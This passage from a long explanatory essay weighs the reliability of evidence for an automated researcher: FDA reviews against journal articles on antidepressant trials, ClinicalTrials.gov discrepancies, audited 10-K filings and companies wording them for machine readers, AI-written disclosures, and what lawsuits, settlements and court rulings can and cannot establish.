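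A positive trial was about three times as likely as any other to lead to a positive article (37 of 38 against 11 of 36, a likelihood ratio of 3.2). The articles were therefore informative, but a reader of one of the 48 positive ones should have been only 77% sure that the trial had succeeded by its own criteria. The usual surface features would have helped little in telling the 37 sound articles from the 11 misleading ones, because all of them had the name and format of a medical journal.

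The drugs also looked more effective in the articles. The usual measure is the effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third more. The articles' figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. Each drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data.

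They could not tell whether companies had held the missing trials back or journals had rejected them. Becker (2015), in *Reporting Of Results In Clinicaltrials.gov And High-Impact Journals*, cites evidence that the more common reason is that researchers never submit such trials. Either way, the effect is the same for a reader trying to estimate how well a drug works.

### Whether the FDA can be the standard

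Turner and colleagues count an article as misleading when it disagrees with the FDA, so their design can't show the FDA to be less reliable than the journals. If the FDA's statisticians were too strict about what makes a trial positive, some of the 11 "misleading" articles might have been right.

Twenty-three trials with 3,449 patients had no article, whether or not the FDA's verdict on them was right. The association between a trial's outcome and its publication also held when the researchers left out the 12 questionable trials, where the agency's judgement mattered most.

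The objection has more force for the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA. But in each case the drug had failed to beat the placebo significantly on the outcome named in the company's own protocol. Two articles gave that result less prominence than a favourable one, and nine left it out. Turner and colleagues accept that the methods agreed with the FDA are not necessarily the best. They argue that somebody who tries several analyses and reports the most favourable will often find an effect that isn't there, and that fixing the analysis in advance prevents this.

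So the FDA's file is a good standard for checking which trials took place and what the planned analysis showed, but a weaker one for judging how much a drug helps patients. If all 74 trials shared a flaw, such as being too short, that flaw would affect the file as well as the journals.

### Newer drugs, and the case of vilazodone

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They call a trial transparently reported if an article about it agrees with the FDA's conclusion.

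| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Other trials reported transparently | 11% | 47% |
| Trials with no article | 23 | 6 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% comes from the later paper, which counted four trials of 37, while the earlier paper counted three of 36. Among the newer drugs, all 15 positive trials were reported transparently, compared with seven of the 15 negative ones. The gap in effect size halved from 0.10 to 0.05, though the researchers could not formally test whether the remaining gap was more than chance. They found no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013.

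Six of the other eight negative trials had no article. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in one article, which pooled them and reported a significant benefit. The article handled patients who dropped out differently from the protocol. Many statisticians would consider the article's method better, so the objection about the FDA's standard has some merit here. With the planned method, however, the pooled effect size was only 0.10 and not significant. The article didn't report the individual results, which were also not significant, until the fifth page of its results section.

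Five of the six trials with no journal article tested vilazodone. Its developers ran seven trials that fit Turner's criteria. The first five were negative and were not published in a journal. Only the last two, which tested 40 mg a day, were positive, and both were published. The five unpublished trials enrolled 2,050 of the 2,927 patients, or 70%. The effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals.

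The company could defend itself by pointing out that most of the early trials used doses of 20 mg or less. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the drug's label clearly recommended, the gap between the FDA's data and the journals nearly disappeared. But this test favours the journals, because the FDA chooses the recommended doses partly based on which ones worked. One of the negative trials also had a group of 97 patients who took 40 to 60 mg.

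The FDA knew about this when it approved the drug in January 2011. According to the *Cross Discipline Team Leader Review* in its file, the reviewers' main concern was that the company had not explored the doses properly, since both successful trials tested only one dose. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Viibryd Dose Selection Was Weak Spot, But Sponsor's Gamble Paid Off* quotes a senior official, Ellis Unger, who called this the application's "Achilles heel". A reader could not have learned any of this from the approval alone, because all 16 drugs in the two studies were approved.

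The failures were public. One review article called the five trials "astonishingly unfavorable" and cited the FDA's documents, and FDA staff published an account of the approval in a psychiatry journal (Laughren, Gobburu and colleagues, 2011, in *Vilazodone*). But an automated researcher that searched only for reports of individual trials would have found two successes out of two, when the record was two out of seven. The error would be fairly small if the question was whether 40 mg works, but much more serious if it was how consistently the drug had beaten a placebo.

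### The public registry

The FDA's reviews cover only drugs that companies want to sell. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers many more trials and has a standard form for reporting results. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results there within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. Registry staff check entries before posting them and can ask for corrections, but they don't reanalyse the patient data.

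Riveros and colleagues took a random sample of 594 drug trials with results in the registry and found no article for half of them. For 202 trials that had both, they compared the registry entry with the article. The registry had complete figures on serious adverse events for 99% of these trials, and the articles for 63%. A serious adverse event is one that kills or endangers a patient, requires a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. The main efficacy results were also complete more often in the registry (79% against 69%). But only 1% of registry entries included the number of people assessed for the trial, compared with 65% of articles. That number helps readers judge whom the results apply to.

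*Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015) examined 300 trials with at least one serious adverse event in the registry, so no article could have left these events out because there were none. Of the 202 trials with a matching article, 26 had articles that did not mention serious adverse events, and four had articles that said there had been none. For six of those 30 trials, the registry listed more than 100 events. Another 139 articles gave the number of events in each group of patients, and in 44 of them the numbers did not match the registry. The registry had more events in 31 of those 44.

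*Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications* (Hartung, Zarin and colleagues, 2014) found much the same in a smaller sample of 110 trials. The number of patients with a serious adverse event differed between the registry and the journal article in 38 trials, and the registry had the higher number in 33 of those.

These results may make the registry look better than it is. All three groups chose trials that had results in the registry, so their samples could not include trials with results only in a journal article. Tang's sample also excluded any trial where the article reported serious adverse events and the registry reported none. Researchers later avoided this problem by starting with 156 trials that the FDA had used to assess the safety of 52 new drugs. The registry had safety results for 58% of these trials and journals had them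 for 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Where results were available, the registry was still more complete than the articles on serious adverse events (100% against 79%), but much less complete on patients who withdrew because of side effects (63% against 93%). The two were about equal on deaths, although the articles reported them sooner. The registry's numbers matched the FDA's own reports no more often than the articles' numbers did.

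The registry is particularly weak on deaths. Hartung and colleagues found that the registry and the article differed on deaths in 28% of 29 trials. The registry has required a separate count of all deaths only since January 2017, so for older trials some deaths may appear only in the article. Articles sometimes include more side effects too. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2022) found five articles whose withdrawal counts differed from the registry's, four of which were higher.

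Becker started instead with articles in leading journals about 95 trials that also had registry results. Half of the 2,089 secondary outcomes were only in the articles, and 20% were only in the registry. Of the 102 main outcomes that she could compare, 21 had different results, and in six cases the difference changed the interpretation. She concluded that the accuracy of both sources was questionable. The problem has continued. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of large, late-stage trials from leading journals. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) warns that reviewers may still not know which source to treat as authoritative when the two differ.

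The FDA's reviews can settle some of these disagreements. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (2016) compared them with the registry for 100 trials of newly approved drugs. The results matched for 107 of 137 main outcomes (78%), and most of the differences were under 10%. But the public reviews gave results for only 19% of the secondary outcomes in the registry. They also often combined side effects from several trials, so the researchers could compare deaths in only 25 of the 62 trials with any deaths. The death counts differed in 17 of those 25. FDA reviewers have each patient's data, but outside readers see only what the reviewers chose to write up.

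### Disclosure, reanalysis or the penalty

The FDA's file could be more reliable than the journals because the company has to disclose everything, because statisticians reanalyse the data, or because the company fears punishment. Disclosure is the explanation with the best evidence.

In the FDA's data on the older antidepressant trials, the effect size was 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones. The articles about those published trials gave 0.41. So about 0.06 of the total gap of 0.10 came from missing trials, and about 0.04 from how the articles presented the rest. A reader could correct the first part without recalculating anything. A reader with the protocols and the company's own figures could correct much of the second part in the same way, since the articles had mostly changed or dropped the planned main outcome.

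Even a list of trials that leaves out their results would be useful. Of the 36 older trials that were not positive, 22 had no article, compared with one of the 38 positive ones, so trials that were not positive were about 23 times as likely to have no article. But a reader can only notice a missing article if there is a record of the trial. None of the six unpublished trials of newer drugs has a registry number in Turner's list. All 22 newer-drug trials with a number reached a journal in some form, compared with two of the eight without one. Registration may not have caused the difference, because the unregistered trials tended to be older, and norms about publication were changing anyway.

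The value of reanalysis is harder to measure because none of these studies counted how often the FDA's statisticians changed a company's numbers. The close match between the registry and the FDA's reviews suggests that companies usually report their main results accurately even where nobody will recalculate them. But all 100 trials in that comparison supported applications to the FDA, so the companies knew that the agency had the underlying data. They might be less careful without that check, so other compulsory filings, such as company annual reports, may not be as accurate.

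The threat of fines doesn't seem to have done much to improve compliance with the registry. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $14,724 per trial per day, or about $5.4 million for a trial that is a year late. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected. A government audit that year found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had not made sure that all its trials complied. The NIH has since sent more than 300 warning letters. In the deterrence inequality, the stated loss is large but the chance of incurring it has been close to zero. Some of the late sponsors may simply have been negligent, since Tang and colleagues cite a study in which reminder emails significantly increased the number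 that posted results.

The registry had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) notes that most of them fall outside the 2007 law's requirements.

The FDA has a stronger hold over companies that apply to it, because they can't sell the drug until it approves the application. It also already has the trial protocols, so it would probably notice if a trial were missing. Withholding a trial is therefore risky and expensive even if nobody takes the company to court. The threat of prosecution may well be important in deterring companies from lying about the data, but these studies don't test that.

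Journals could adopt part of this system without a regulator. Under a format called Registered Reports, editors review the plan and make a preliminary decision to publish before the study takes place, so the results can't influence that decision. More than 300 journals offered it by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

For now, a company that wanted to influence automated researchers would find it much easier to publish more articles than to alter the FDA's file. Some trials are already published more than once for ordinary reasons. In Riveros's comparison, 18 of the 202 trials had between two and 14 publications each. Software that counted each article as a separate study would give those trials too much weight. It could usually avoid this by grouping articles with the same trial registry number, but 42 of the 202 main articles did not include one.

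## Company annual reports and the machines that read them

Publicly traded American companies must file an annual report, called Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets. As with a drug company's application to the FDA, disclosure is compulsory and lying can be a crime. The main difference is how the filings are checked. FDA statisticians recalculate a trial's results from the patient data, while SEC staff mostly read the filing and send the company questions. An outside accounting firm, which the company pays, examines the underlying records.

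### Who stands behind the report

A 10-K describes a company's business, the risks it faces and any important lawsuits against it. It also contains the year's accounts and a section called management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which executives explain the results in their own words. The chief executive, the chief financial officer, the head of accounting and a majority of the directors sign it.

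The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the report personally. They state that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important enough to matter to an investor, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million. For a wilful violation, the limits are 20 years and $5 million. The SEC can also seek fines and ask a court to bar officers from running another public company, and shareholders can sue for their losses.

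The auditor tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement. This check is only partly hostile, because an accounting firm may face lawsuits and lose its reputation if it misses a fraud, but may lose the client if it asks too many awkward questions. The audit doesn't cover the MD&A, which the auditor only has to read for inconsistencies with the accounts.

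### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Researchers can count the frauds that come to light, but to know how common fraud is, they also need to know what share stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest American accounting firms. In late 2001, an accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron, whose books Andersen had audited. Andersen soon collapsed too, and its other clients, which included about a fifth of all large listed companies, had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals.

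The study covers 2,757 companies with more than $750 million in assets, 353 of them former Andersen clients. Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and was exposed by the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred misconduct that was already under way.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had misbehaved as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done. If both are true, the exposure rate among Andersen's former clients is the true rate of misconduct. Dividing the exposure rate among other companies by this rate gives the share of misconduct that normally comes to light.

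Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are the simplest example. The published figures imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) restated their accounts. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so normally only about a third of such misstatements would come to light.

| Type of misconduct | Cases in the experiment | Share that normally comes to light | Companies doing it in an average year and later exposed | Estimated share of companies doing it |
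|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Misconduct leading to SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Misstatements other than clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud alleged in lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |

For the last column, Dyck and colleagues used a detection rate of 33% in every row, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They got this rate by combining the first and third types, which new auditors were most likely to uncover. Dividing 3.4% by 33% gives their main result, that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The fraud is "alleged" because the companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

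The 10% figure therefore combines a detection rate for accounting problems with a count of lawsuits, some of which had nothing to do with accounting. Sotheby's shareholders, for example, sued the auction house for failing to disclose that price-fixing had raised its revenue. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% lowers the estimate to 7%. Dyck and colleagues think 47% is too high, because a new auditor would probably not have uncovered price-fixing at a former Andersen client. That is a good reason to think the true figure is above 7%, but it doesn't show that other frauds stay hidden at the same rate as accounting frauds.

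They call their estimates lower bounds, since the true rates would be higher if the extra scrutiny missed any misconduct. But the estimates would be too high if Andersen's clients had already been worse than other companies. Two tests suggest they probably weren't. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were never significantly worse, although slightly more of them had misstated their accounts (16.4% against 13.7%). From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar exposure rates. Neither test rules out that new auditors were unusually strict about a disgraced predecessor's judgement calls, which would have produced restatements without any fraud.

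Other methods give higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 chief financial officers that estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. One statistical model estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. These studies define misconduct differently, which partly explains the range. The 41% in the table needs similar care, because it includes misstatements that may have made little difference to anyone.

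### What this means for a reader

These percentages don't measure the share of statements in 10-Ks that are false. A company that invents revenue may still report its debts, factories and number of employees correctly, so a randomly chosen statement is probably much more than 90% likely to be true. The risk is greater for revenue and profit, because a dishonest manager gains most by changing those figures.

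The study also gives rough values for the deterrence inequality. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that exposure costs a company 25% of its market value, almost entirely through lost reputation. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the expected loss is about 8% of the company's value, or $83 million for a company worth $1 billion. Few lies are worth that much to shareholders, but a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares bears only about $830,000 of the loss, so a $2 million bonus for meeting a profit target could make the lie worthwhile for her.

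Personal certification under Sarbanes-Oxley gives the executive who signs more to lose. The experiment can't show whether certification works, because the misconduct studied began before the law existed. The experiment therefore tests audited accounts and the older penalties, but not the signatures that make falsifying a 10-K look so risky today.

It would be more useful to know whether a 10-K is more accurate than the same company's other statements. Turner and colleagues could compare two accounts of the same drug trials, but no study seems to have made a similar comparison between 10-Ks and press releases or earnings calls (in which executives present results to investors and answer questions). The likelihood ratio for a claim's appearance in a 10-K is therefore unknown. It is probably above 1, because nobody has to certify or audit a press release in the same way. But the difference in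 accuracy may be modest, since companies usually take the figures in both from the same accounts, and the law against misleading investors also covers press releases and earnings calls.

### How companies responded to machine readers

Investment firms have long used software to read filings, so annual reports (10-Ks) are an early test of what happens when writers know that machines are reading. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* using the download logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler.

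Cao and colleagues report that, by this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports in the week after publication rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016. Their share of all downloads doubled from 39% to 78%. The heaviest users among the investors they could identify were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade using mathematical models. A download doesn't prove that software analysed the report, but very few people read 50 companies' reports in a day.

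The researchers estimated how many machines would read a new report from the average number of machine downloads of the company's reports over the previous year. Companies with more expected machine readers produced reports whose tables and numbers were easier for software to extract. There was no such relationship for downloads by people. This adaptation is harmless and helps automated researchers as much as hedge funds.

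The changes in wording are more worrying. Software often judged a report's tone by counting negative words, and for years researchers and investors relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. It suited finance badly, because almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not normally negative in a financial report. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that are negative in finance, which became the leading lists for this software. Their publication created a natural experiment for testing whether companies write for machines. If they do, companies with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new lists after 2011, but not the Harvard words.

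Cao and colleagues found that companies with many and few machine readers followed similar trends in the two kinds of words until 2011, then diverged. After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with about one fewer word from the new list per 1,000 words, compared with an average of about 16. Use of the Harvard words did not fall, and rose slightly in one version of the analysis, which suggests that some writers replaced words on the new list with other negative words. A draft of the new list had been online since 2009, so some companies may have reacted early, but that would make the change after 2011 look smaller.

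Among words that only the new list counts as negative, "restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "alleged" had some of the largest falls in frequency. The ten words with the biggest percentage falls became 10% to 35% less frequent. This comparison covers all companies, including those with few machine readers, so other causes may have contributed.

Google's release of BERT in 2018 provided a second test. BERT is a language model that considers words in the context of a sentence, so swapping a word for a synonym is less likely to change how it classifies the sentence. The EDGAR logs had ended in 2017, so Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership from the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. After 2018, companies with more of these investors reduced, relative to other companies, the proportion of MD&A sentences that BERT classed as negative.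 There is less evidence for this than for the word list, because the data include only one year after BERT's release, 2019.

Some executives also changed how they speak. Luke Ellis, then head of the investment company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might react to. Cao and colleagues used voice-analysis software on a sample of about 43,000 recorded earnings calls. Managers' voices scored as more positive at companies with more machine readers, even after the researchers adjusted for how far earnings had beaten or missed forecasts.

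### Why lawsuits limited the gaming

Making a report sound more cheerful can expose a company to legal risk. An investor who loses money can quote an overoptimistic passage in a lawsuit, and securities law covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. Cao and colleagues therefore expected companies at greater risk of lawsuits to change their wording less. After 2011, the shift away from the new list's negative words was about 40% smaller among the quarter of companies whose industries had the highest predicted risk than among the rest.

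Companies that were about to raise more money from investors, and so had more to gain, shifted about a third further than the rest, although this difference was statistically weaker. Both results fit the deterrence inequality, since companies gamed more when the gain was larger and less when the expected loss was larger. But the measure of lawsuit risk applies to whole industries, so something else about those industries could explain part of the difference. Even the high-risk companies changed their wording, so the threat of a lawsuit reduced the gaming without preventing it.

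### Changes of tone and changes of fact

Suppose the heater company from earlier changes "sales declined 4%" to "sales were 4% below last year's". A program that counts negative words will score the new wording as less negative, but one that extracts the sales figure will get the same answer from both.

The word-list results mostly concern this kind of change. Cao and colleagues did not test whether companies changed their figures or concealed events to get better scores from machines. They did check whether companies simply had less bad news to report after the financial crisis, and the results held when they accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. The BERT results are harder to interpret, because a company can reduce its negative sentences by rewording them or by leaving some bad news out.

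After 2011, the tone of filings also became less useful for predicting share returns. This fits with companies having learned to manage their tone, but investors' use of the published word list could have had the same effect, since trading on a known signal tends to remove the profit from it. Either way, an automated researcher should be much more cautious about the tone of a 10-K than about its figures. If it searches for bad news, it should look for the events themselves and not just for words like "restatement", which companies have learned to avoid.

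Counting how often a company mentions a topic can also mislead. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared SEC filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. Passages about AI grew about sixfold, but passages describing AI that the company said it was using grew only about threefold. Software that treated every mention as evidence of use would therefore overstate the growth in use. The study did not verify that the systems existed or worked. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that many warnings about AI were generic or gave few details about how the company would reduce the risk. A vague warning takes little effort to write and is hard to prove false, even in a document that the chief executive has certified.

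### Reports written with language models

Companies now also use language models to write their disclosures. A common estimate is that AI wrote up to 4.5% of the new text in 2024. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* repeats the figure without naming its source. The original research examined earnings press releases, prepared remarks for earnings calls, risk descriptions, MD&A sections and IPO filings. The researchers first tested a commercial detector on realistic samples and found that it reliably identified even small amounts of AI text. They then found AI text in all five kinds of disclosure. The 4.5% is the top of the range and covers only new text, and companies reuse much of their wording from year to year.

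*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) gives a much higher figure for corporate press releases, up to 24% of the text by late 2024. That study used a different method and covered more than half a million press releases of all kinds, so the gap between 4.5% and 24% doesn't show how much more carefully companies write their filings. Both studies stop in 2024, and companies probably use AI more now, as other writers do. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a detector on documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. It flagged almost none of the text from 2021, but an average of 5% in the American documents from 2026 and 7% in the Chinese ones. In a July 2026 crawl, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the web pages dating from after ChatGPT's release, though this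 counts pages with some AI text, not the share of text that AI wrote.

These detectors can miss AI text that somebody has paraphrased, and they don't measure how much help a writer got with planning or research. In a 2025 survey that CommPRO cites, nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI at work. CommPRO advises companies that want to do well in searches and AI summaries to use "sentiment-suppressed and streamlined language". This advice comes from a student project on four companies, so it is weak evidence that the technique works. But it shows that some communications professionals are openly thinking about how to write for machines.

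It is unclear whether AI text makes filings less informative. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences about risk from American companies' filings between 2019 and 2024. Sentences that a classifier flagged as AI-generated increased by 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and investors seemed to learn less from sections where AI was more involved. But this means the classifier also flagged many sentences written before the launch. Few companies can have been using language models then, so it was probably also flagging formulaic text written by people. Investors may have learned less from those sections because they were formulaic, whether or not AI wrote them.

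*More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was more positive. The language didn't seem to help managers mislead investors, and managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied on it less. This is some reassurance about calls in general, but it doesn't show that any particular statement is true. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) raises the possibility that the MD&A will become "structured for machine approval but detached from financial reality". Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened, but the MD&A is more exposed to the problem than the accounts because auditors check it less thoroughly.

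Language models reduce the effort of writing a filing much more than they reduce the penalty for a false one. A company can draft a page about its risks in seconds, but somebody still has to verify it. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* said, "you have to stand behind what it says". An automated researcher should therefore give a 10-K no extra credit for length or polish, though a specific figure in the audited accounts is still risky to falsify.

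Machine readers may also affect which facts companies publish. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* finds that voluntary disclosures fell after ChatGPT's release at companies whose disclosures AI processed more heavily. The study offers two reasons. AI tools sometimes invent information, which makes it harder for investors to notice that a company is deliberately withholding something. Investors who know the tools make mistakes also discount what companies do publish, so publishing brings less benefit. A company can drop an optional sales forecast, but its 10-K must still include audited accounts.

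## Court records, from complaint to ruling

A company writes its own 10-K and has to answer for all of it, but most of the papers in a court file come from opposing parties who are trying to win. The parties contradict each other, and the judge may not have decided yet who is right. The Second Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court in New York, warned the public about this when it ordered the release of sealed papers from a defamation suit. The judges wrote that even critical readers may take the words "court papers" as a sign of reliability, and that "this would be a mistake".

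### The complaint

Suppose a customer sues the heater company after a fire at his home. His complaint says that the heater overheated and that the company's engineer faked the 10,000-hour test. He pays a filing fee and for some of a lawyer's time, or less if he has a chatbot write the complaint. Court staff add it to the file without checking whether it is true. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, whoever signs it certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. A judge may fine anyone who breaks this rule or make them pay the other side's legal fees, but doesn't have to.

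Many claims end before a court decides whether they are true. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 6,779 closed claims. Of these, 65.9% were dropped by the claimant or dismissed by a court, and 22.8% were settled, so at most about 11% reached a verdict.

If the customer told a newspaper that the engineer faked the test, she could sue him for defamation, but he can say the same thing in his complaint without that risk. New York, for example, gives people absolute immunity from defamation claims over what they say in connection with a court case. This litigation privilege lets people bring a grievance to court without fear of being sued for describing it, but it also removes one of the penalties for lying. The Second Circuit concluded, based on legal reasoning rather than measurement, that allegations in court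 documents "might be less credible than those published elsewhere".

The privilege covers only statements that are relevant to the dispute, so the engineer could in theory still sue over a gratuitous remark about her marriage. Courts rarely enforce this limit, though, and the Second Circuit urged them to revive it. Judges can also strike scandalous material from a filing, or state on the record that an accusation seems to lack credibility.

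A separate privilege helps the accusation spread. New York protects anyone who publishes a fair and true report of a court proceeding, even if they act out of malice, according to a federal appeals ruling on FindLaw. The District of Columbia's protection is weaker and can lapse if the publisher acted with actual malice. A New York newspaper can therefore report that the customer accuses the engineer of fraud without finding out whether she committed it. If ten newspapers do this, an automated researcher will find ten articles that all depend on one unsworn allegation.

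The complaint is still better evidence than an anonymous post. By filing it, the customer has invited the company's lawyers to challenge his story, and if they succeed, he may have spent a lot of money for nothing. But when he files, they haven't challenged it yet.

### Testimony and the documents that companies must hand over

Some forms of sworn testimony are checked much more than others. An affidavit is a written statement that a witness swears is true. A lawyer often drafts it, and nobody from the other side questions the witness before it is filed. In a deposition, opposing counsel questions the witness under oath before the trial, sometimes for a whole day. A false statement in either is perjury, but the Second Circuit describes prosecutions for perjury in civil cases as "exceedingly rare", so the maximum sentence is a poor guide to the punishment a lying witness can expect. A witness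 has more reason to worry that the opposing lawyer will expose the lie and use it to win the case, a risk that is much greater in a deposition than in an affidavit.

During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The heater company would have to produce its test logs and the emails about them, and a judge could punish it for hiding or destroying them. Collecting the documents can cost a great deal, but they are useful because disclosure is compulsory and most were not written for the public. An engineer who emails a colleague that the heater failed after 6,000 hours has little reason to make it up.

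Lawsuits over the marketing of gabapentin, which Pfizer sold as Neurontin, brought out internal company documents. Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009), in *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use*, compared these documents with the company's journal articles. The documents covered 20 trials of uses the FDA had not approved. Only 12 of the trials had been published, and in eight of those the published main outcome differed from the one in the protocol. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to find the same two problems, unpublished trials and changed outcomes, with antidepressants. But those reviews generally cover the uses a company wants approved, so they would have been much less help with gabapentin's unapproved uses.

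The case shows that discovery can reveal what journals and their reviewers missed. It can't show how often this happens, because people remember Neurontin for the damaging documents and don't build archives of cases whose emails were unremarkable. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to use, and Kay Dickersin, who co-wrote the study, had served as an expert witness for the plaintiffs. Both facts matter less here than they would for a few striking emails, because the study compared protocols with articles, and other researchers can repeat that comparison.

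Most material from discovery never becomes public. As the Second Circuit explains, the public has a strong claim to see trial evidence, a weaker claim to see papers about discovery disputes, and no such claim to see documents that the parties merely exchange. An automated researcher that finds no damaging emails in the heater company's court file should not conclude that there were none.

### Settlements and rulings

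A settlement costs the defendant money, but defendants sometimes pay because a trial would cost more, and the agreement often states that nobody admits fault. *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006) is a rare measure of how much an outsider can learn from a payment. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed malpractice claims, drawn at random from five insurers, and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient.

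Claimants received money in 73% of the cases where the reviewers found a harmful error (653 of 889) and in 27% of the cases where they found no error or no injury (151 of 552). The likelihood ratio of a payment is therefore about 2.7. The reviewers found a harmful error in 62% of all claims, 81% of paid claims and 37% of unpaid claims. Payments were also larger on average for claims due to error. *Over half of compensation for medical malpractice claims goes toward administrative expenses*, a summary of the study, gives an average of $521,560 for these claims and $313,205 for paid claims without evidence of error or injury. Some of the reviewers' judgements were close calls, and insurers in other fields may settle more or less readily.

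A judge's findings after a contested trial are usually the best-checked part of the file. Each side could question the other's witnesses, the judge has to give reasons, and the loser can appeal. The judge faces no fine for getting a fact wrong, so the findings are reliable almost entirely because opposing parties can challenge the evidence and the ruling.

However, many rulings contain no findings of this kind. When the heater company asks the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, the judge assumes the customer's factual claims are true and asks whether they would entitle him to anything. The resulting opinion may describe the faked test in detail, although nobody has produced evidence that it was faked. Even after a trial, a finding in a civil case normally means only that the claim is more likely than not to be true. And if a defendant never turns up, the plaintiff can win by default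 without anyone arguing the other side.

### Lists of lawsuits as a record of fraud

Researchers who study corporate fraud seldom have a ruling to rely on. Companies rarely admit fraud, and trials that prove it are almost nonexistent, according to Yust's *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*. Researchers therefore use databases of lawsuits, restatements and regulatory actions, as Dyck and colleagues did when they estimated how much fraud stays hidden.

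Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, examined four of these databases. Two list restatements, one lists shareholder class actions, and one lists the SEC's accounting enforcement releases. More than 150 papers had used at least one of them. The researchers compared the databases with detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which regulators had penalised a company for misrepresenting its finances. These histories include press releases, news reports, lawsuits and official announcements, and average about ten events per case.

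Karpoff reports that 57% to 97% of the events in each of the four databases were unrelated to fraud, judging by regulators' charges. Each database omitted, or effectively omitted, 13% to 61% of the events it was supposed to contain. On average, each database's first entry about a case came 109 to 1,008 days after the misconduct became public. When the team replaced one database with another at random, only 39% of research results held up.

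An earlier draft, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2014), uses 1,099 cases and gives separate figures for each database. These figures differ somewhat from those in the final version.

| Database | What it lists | Entries that led to no official fraud charge | Relevant events missing |
|---|---|---|---|
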